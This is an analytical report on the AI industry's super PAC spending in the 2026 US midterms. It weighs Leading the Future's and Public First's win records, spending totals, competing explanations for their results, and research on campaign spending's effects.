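Real voters often lack the information a poll gives respondents, because the advertisements seldom mention AI. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed in primaries had won, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted. That record is evidence against a large penalty, though weaker than it looks, because the network often chose incumbents and favourites who would probably have won anyway.

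Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded by unions and progressive groups, spent $250,000 in June on two videos to tell New Yorkers that AI billionaires wanted to stop Bores. Adam Green, a board member of its sister nonprofit, told Wimbish that the aim was to turn the industry's volume of advertising "from an asset to a liability". He compared the industry's advertising to Elon Musk's spending on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, which he said had driven opponents to the polls. Bores lost, but his defeat is a poor test of the idea because the videos appeared after early voting had begun and were a tiny part of the advertising in the race.

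The Illinois Senate primary is more encouraging for the critics. Stratton, who had attacked Krishnamoorthi over his Palantir donations, won the nomination even though the crypto group Fairshake spent more than $10 million against her, according to Fortune (2026). But the Palantir donations came directly from a company tied to deportations, an issue many Democratic voters already cared about. The same attack would be harder to make convincingly against a candidate who had received no such donations and whose outside supporters talked only about health care.

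## How the critics' predictions fared in the 2026 elections

Early in 2026, many critics of Leading the Future feared that its money would buy a Congress friendly to the AI industry. Another critic, Brad Carson of the rival network Public First, expected the spending to fail because the public already distrusted AI.

Leading the Future's candidates won nearly all their primaries. In the general election, the network mostly avoided close races and lost the most expensive one it entered, while Democrats won both houses of Congress. The spending did not produce a friendly Congress, but it is much less clear that a backlash against AI was the reason.

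### The spring primaries

Texas, North Carolina and Illinois held primaries in March, and some Texas races went to a runoff in May. The table lists the candidates in those states for whom reporters gave a dollar figure for AI industry support. The Texas figures come from The Texas Tribune and mostly cover spending only through March, so the final totals may have been higher.

| Candidate | State | Network | Spending | Primary result |
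|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas | Leading the Future | $747,000 | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Texas | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Won |
| Jace Yarbrough (R) | Texas | Leading the Future | Almost $130,000 | Won when his runoff opponent withdrew |
| Tom Sell (R) | Texas | Leading the Future | $579,000 | Won in the runoff |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Won |
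| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois | Leading the Future | More than $1 million | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois | Leading the Future | More than $1 million | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina | Public First | More than $1.6 million | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas | Public First | Almost $480,000 | Won in the runoff |
| Alex Mealer (R) | Texas | Public First | $234,000 | Won |
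| Colin Allred (D) | Texas | Public First | Almost $150,000 | Won in the runoff |

Several of these results, including all the contested runoffs, are inferred from CNBC's count in early July. By then, Jackson was the only candidate backed by Leading the Future who had lost, and Alex Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost.

Leading the Future won six of these seven races. Measured by money, its record was a little worse, because Jackson, who lost, was one of the two candidates it spent the most on and accounted for more than a fifth of the total. Nationally, 25 of the 26 candidates it backed whose primaries were over by July had won.

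### Why a high win rate proves little

Suppose a group supports 18 strong favourites, each with a 95 percent chance of winning, and two candidates in toss-ups. Even if its money has no effect, the group should expect 17.1 wins from the favourites and one from the toss-ups, a win rate of about 90 percent.

If its advertisements worked very well and raised the chance of winning each toss-up from 50 to 75 percent, the expected number of wins would rise only from 18.1 to 18.6, so nobody could tell from the final tally whether the advertisements had worked.

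After the November election, a spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, one more than expected by chance. Her figures cover one race fewer than Fairshake's.

White did not publish the same split for Leading the Future, but she found in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) that no major crypto or AI network had supported an underdog. Across both industries, safe bets made up 61 percent of the contests but only 18 percent of the dollars. A count of races therefore gives a lot of weight to safe contests in which the groups spent little.

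White's tracker showed a similar difference for the primaries. In *Election results*, she counted 88 seats where crypto or AI groups had spent money on a primary, and they got the result they wanted in 80. But only 72 percent of the money was spent on the winning side. Citation Needed, which runs the tracker, counts a goal as achieved when a supported candidate wins or an opposed one loses, whether or not the spending affected the result.

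But some of the primaries Leading the Future spent money on were competitive. In Texas it concentrated on open seats with crowded fields, where voters may know little about any of the candidates. Gober's race is probably the strongest case that the money helped, since the network paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him.

*'I got crushed'*, a Los Angeles Times report by Wieder, describes how Al Olszewski lost a Republican House primary in Montana by 30 points after the network spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. Olszewski said that, as a grassroots candidate, he could not compete with that kind of money. The advertising may have hurt him, but 30 points is a very large margin for advertising alone to produce, and his opponent would probably have won anyway.

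### The retreat before November

Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries and $8.5 million on the general election by October 30, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). If the 5 percent refers to the whole $59.2 million, contested races received about $3 million.

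Leading the Future had the money to spend more on the general election than it did. Its lead super PAC had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending another $10 million to each of its two party arms, Axios reported. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left, according to WIRED figures cited in Stan's article.

South Carolina's Senate race was the main exception. Stan reported that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gave a lower figure, nearly $4.1 million, for all AI money behind Graham. White published the morning after the election and Stan a day later, so reports of last-minute purchases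 may explain the difference. White's figure includes Graham's primary runoff. Stan's probably does too, since otherwise almost half of the network's $10 million in general election spending would have gone to this one race.

White's election roundup included eight competitive races in which AI groups had supported the Republican at some stage. The Republican lost seven of them:

- Senate races in South Carolina, Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas.
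- House races in North Carolina's 1st district and Alabama's 2nd.

Only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Public First had spent $263,000 on his primary. This fits Fortune's finding, which Stan cites, that most Republicans supported by either AI camp lost in the closest races.

But Leading the Future had spent money in only two of the eight races, in South Carolina and North Carolina. In North Carolina it had helped Buckhout win her primary, and then Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the general election. The AI money in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, and in Alabama it came from Public First, which had spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in his primary. The losses were therefore a bad result for AI money in general, but most of them are weak evidence about this fund.

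Public First also succeeded in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. Two of the House Democrats Leading the Future had endorsed, Josh Gottheimer and Ritchie Torres, won safe seats in races that were over early on election night. AI and crypto super PACs had spent about $2.8 million supporting Torres, all but $5,000 of it in his primary.

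### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election spending range from $37 million to $79 million. The earliest figures in the table are from June, when Wieder and CNBC counted only the two main networks and Fortune (2026) also counted the smaller groups. In August, Jenkins used White's tracker, which also covers the smaller groups.

| Date in 2026 | Total spent | Groups covered | Source |
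|---|---|---|---|
| June, before New York's primary | More than $37 million | Two main networks | Wieder |
| June 26 | More than $50 million | All AI super PACs | Fortune |
| End of June | At least $44 million | Two main networks | CNBC |
| August 16 | $55.5 million | All AI super PACs | Jenkins |
| October 30 | $59.2 million | Two main networks | The Intercept |
| November 3 | $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 seats | White |

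The last two figures are only four days apart but differ by almost $20 million. Chris Larsen's super PAC, Dream NYC, Guardrails Alliance and Alliance for a Better Future account for at least $7.5 million of the difference. Spending in the final days and by other small groups probably makes up much of the rest.

Of White's $79 million, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. About $27 million of the Democratic share was spent on one race, the Manhattan primary that Bores lost. Excluding that race, AI groups spent about $23 million to help Democrats, less than they spent to help Republicans.

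Leading the Future's own total is less certain, but it probably spent between $35 million and $50 million on federal elections, well under half of the $125 million it announced in January. It had spent more than $24 million on federal races by the end of June and about $10 million on the general election, which makes at least $34 million before counting the late summer primaries. The upper limit is based on the $75.85 million in outside gifts that the network's super PACs had disclosed. If just over $20 million of that remained, they had paid out about $55 million, including overheads and $3 million to a committee in Florida.

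### Three explanations

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and AI systems that people had not asked for and that might take their jobs. The ballot measures are good evidence of this hostility, as Stan reported that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local contests.

It is less certain that this hostility decided congressional races. A person who votes against a nearby data centre can still choose a candidate for Congress because of prices or President Trump. In late October, Democrats tried to make the connection with $4 million of advertisements about AI against Republican incumbents in four swing House districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). Even if those incumbents lost, the advertisements may not have been the reason, since many other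 Republicans also lost that night.

The second explanation is that 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans. In the Transformer article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) reported the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They had won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, which many people had considered out of reach.

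Crypto's results support this explanation. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that several of that industry's most prominent candidates also lost. By White's count, crypto super PACs spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race, which the Democrat Sherrod Brown won. Crypto provokes far less anger than AI data centres do, so a common cause seems more likely. Public First's loss in Alabama is also hard to explain as a revolt against AI companies' deregulation agenda, since Public First supports regulation.

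A better test would compare the Republicans whom Leading the Future supported with other Republicans in similar seats. If the AI connection lost votes for the group's candidates, they should have done worse than the national swing predicts. Even that comparison might be inconclusive, because so few races were competitive.

The third explanation concerns the network's motive. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim of supporting candidates in safe seats "may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because a few members can be enough to block a bill. On this view, avoiding close races made sense, because a donor who spends $5 million on a toss-up has about an even chance of making an enemy, while giving $500,000 to help a certain winner earns some goodwill.

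These explanations can all be partly right. Leading the Future may have kept to safe seats because of public hostility, while the national swing defeated the few candidates it supported elsewhere. But the network also favoured likely winners in the primaries, before its retreat, so fear of a backlash cannot fully explain that strategy.

### How much advertising changes votes

Political scientists have long found that campaign spending matters less than people might expect from the sums involved. Well-funded candidates often win, but donors also like to give to likely winners. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994), Steven Levitt partly avoided this problem by studying pairs of candidates who ran against each other more than once. Because the candidates stayed the same, changes in their spending were easier to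 connect to changes in the vote. He found that spending had an extremely small effect.

Field experiments give stronger evidence because researchers choose at random which voters a campaign contacts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 such experiments. Its best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet or a visit rarely changes that. The paper did find meaningful effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party.

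Most of those experiments tested visits, calls and mail, whereas super PACs rely heavily on television. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Alan Gerber and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign that randomized where and when his ads ran. The ads raised his support considerably, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

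This research suggests that Leading the Future was right to spend mostly on primaries. In a safe district, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and advertising is more likely to change the result of a primary than of a general election. The research also suggests that $4.8 million was unlikely to save Graham in a year when her party was losing nearly everywhere. But none of these studies looked at AI super PACs, and even a small effect can decide a very close race.

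### The verdicts

Few observers thought that the industry had got its money's worth. In June, after 35 elections, Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting "very little in return", although Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told the magazine it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure. After the election, WIRED concluded that Leading the Future had not really affected the midterms. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Altman had an interest in distancing his company from an unpopular fund, but his remark is still notable because OpenAI's president helped pay for it.

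Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates what happened in the races, since Leading the Future had barely taken part in most of the close ones and Public First had its own losses. The phrase better describes how the results may affect the industry's plans in Congress.

Journalists disagreed about how much AI affected the results. Chow (2026), in TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win. Hashim thought AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, but he expected strong AI legislation to become much more likely. Hashim's view fits the evidence better, because Democrats also won in many places where data centres were not a prominent issue.

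*Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article published by *In These Times* on November 16, made the strongest claim. Spending backfires only if it leaves the donor worse off than spending nothing. Many of the industry's candidates lost, but those losses alone don't show that the industry would have been better off spending nothing.

In July, Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt told Axios that the network's resources would let it "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, a candidate it backs who wins a primary in a safe seat and then easily wins in November is a success, whichever party controls Congress.

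### Influence without winning races

Researchers who spoke to The Texas Tribune in the spring disagreed about whether electing such candidates would change policy. Paul Jorgensen of the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley said the money would "absolutely" influence Congress's decisions on AI. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin thought the groups were choosing "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them. He added that new members may have little say, and that policy would depend on which party held the majority and who sat on which committees. His caution looks wise after the Democratic victory, although Leading the Future had also endorsed Democrats.

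There is good evidence that donations buy access. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman had a political organisation ask 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. Some offices were told that the supporters were donors, and others only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available to the donors. However, the experiment didn't test whether donations change votes, and it concerned direct donations. Candidates might feel less gratitude for a super PAC's advertisements, or more, since the advertisements can be worth far more to them.

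The evidence for policy gains is weaker. *Quid Pro Quo? Corporate Returns to Campaign Contributions* (Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, 2020) compared companies whose favoured candidates narrowly won with companies whose candidates narrowly lost. If a favoured candidate's victory were worth a lot to a company, the first group's share prices should have risen relative to the second's, but the paper found no such rise. It studied ordinary corporate donations, which are far smaller than $125 million.

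Threats may influence politicians differently from gifts, and Molly White told Michigan Public in June that "sending a message to other candidates" was a major purpose of the AI super PACs. The main example is again Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. CNBC noted that after Fairshake's 2024 campaign, Congress passed a law on stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the value of assets such as the dollar) and made progress on another bill the industry wanted. The industry also donated to Trump, which again makes it hard to judge how much Fairshake contributed to these results.

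White argued after the election that Brown's victory in Ohio had given lawmakers much less reason to fear crypto money. Leading the Future has not suffered a defeat on that scale, and the one legislator it spent heavily to stop lost. It still has about $20 million, and its donors could easily add more.

By the end of November, Congress had not passed the law Leading the Future wanted to override state AI rules. This is only weak evidence that the fund lacked influence, because it may have kept some lawmakers silent, which is hard to measure. Votes in the Congress that meets in January 2027 will be more informative, especially if the Democrats the fund supported vote differently on preemption from colleagues with similar districts and views.
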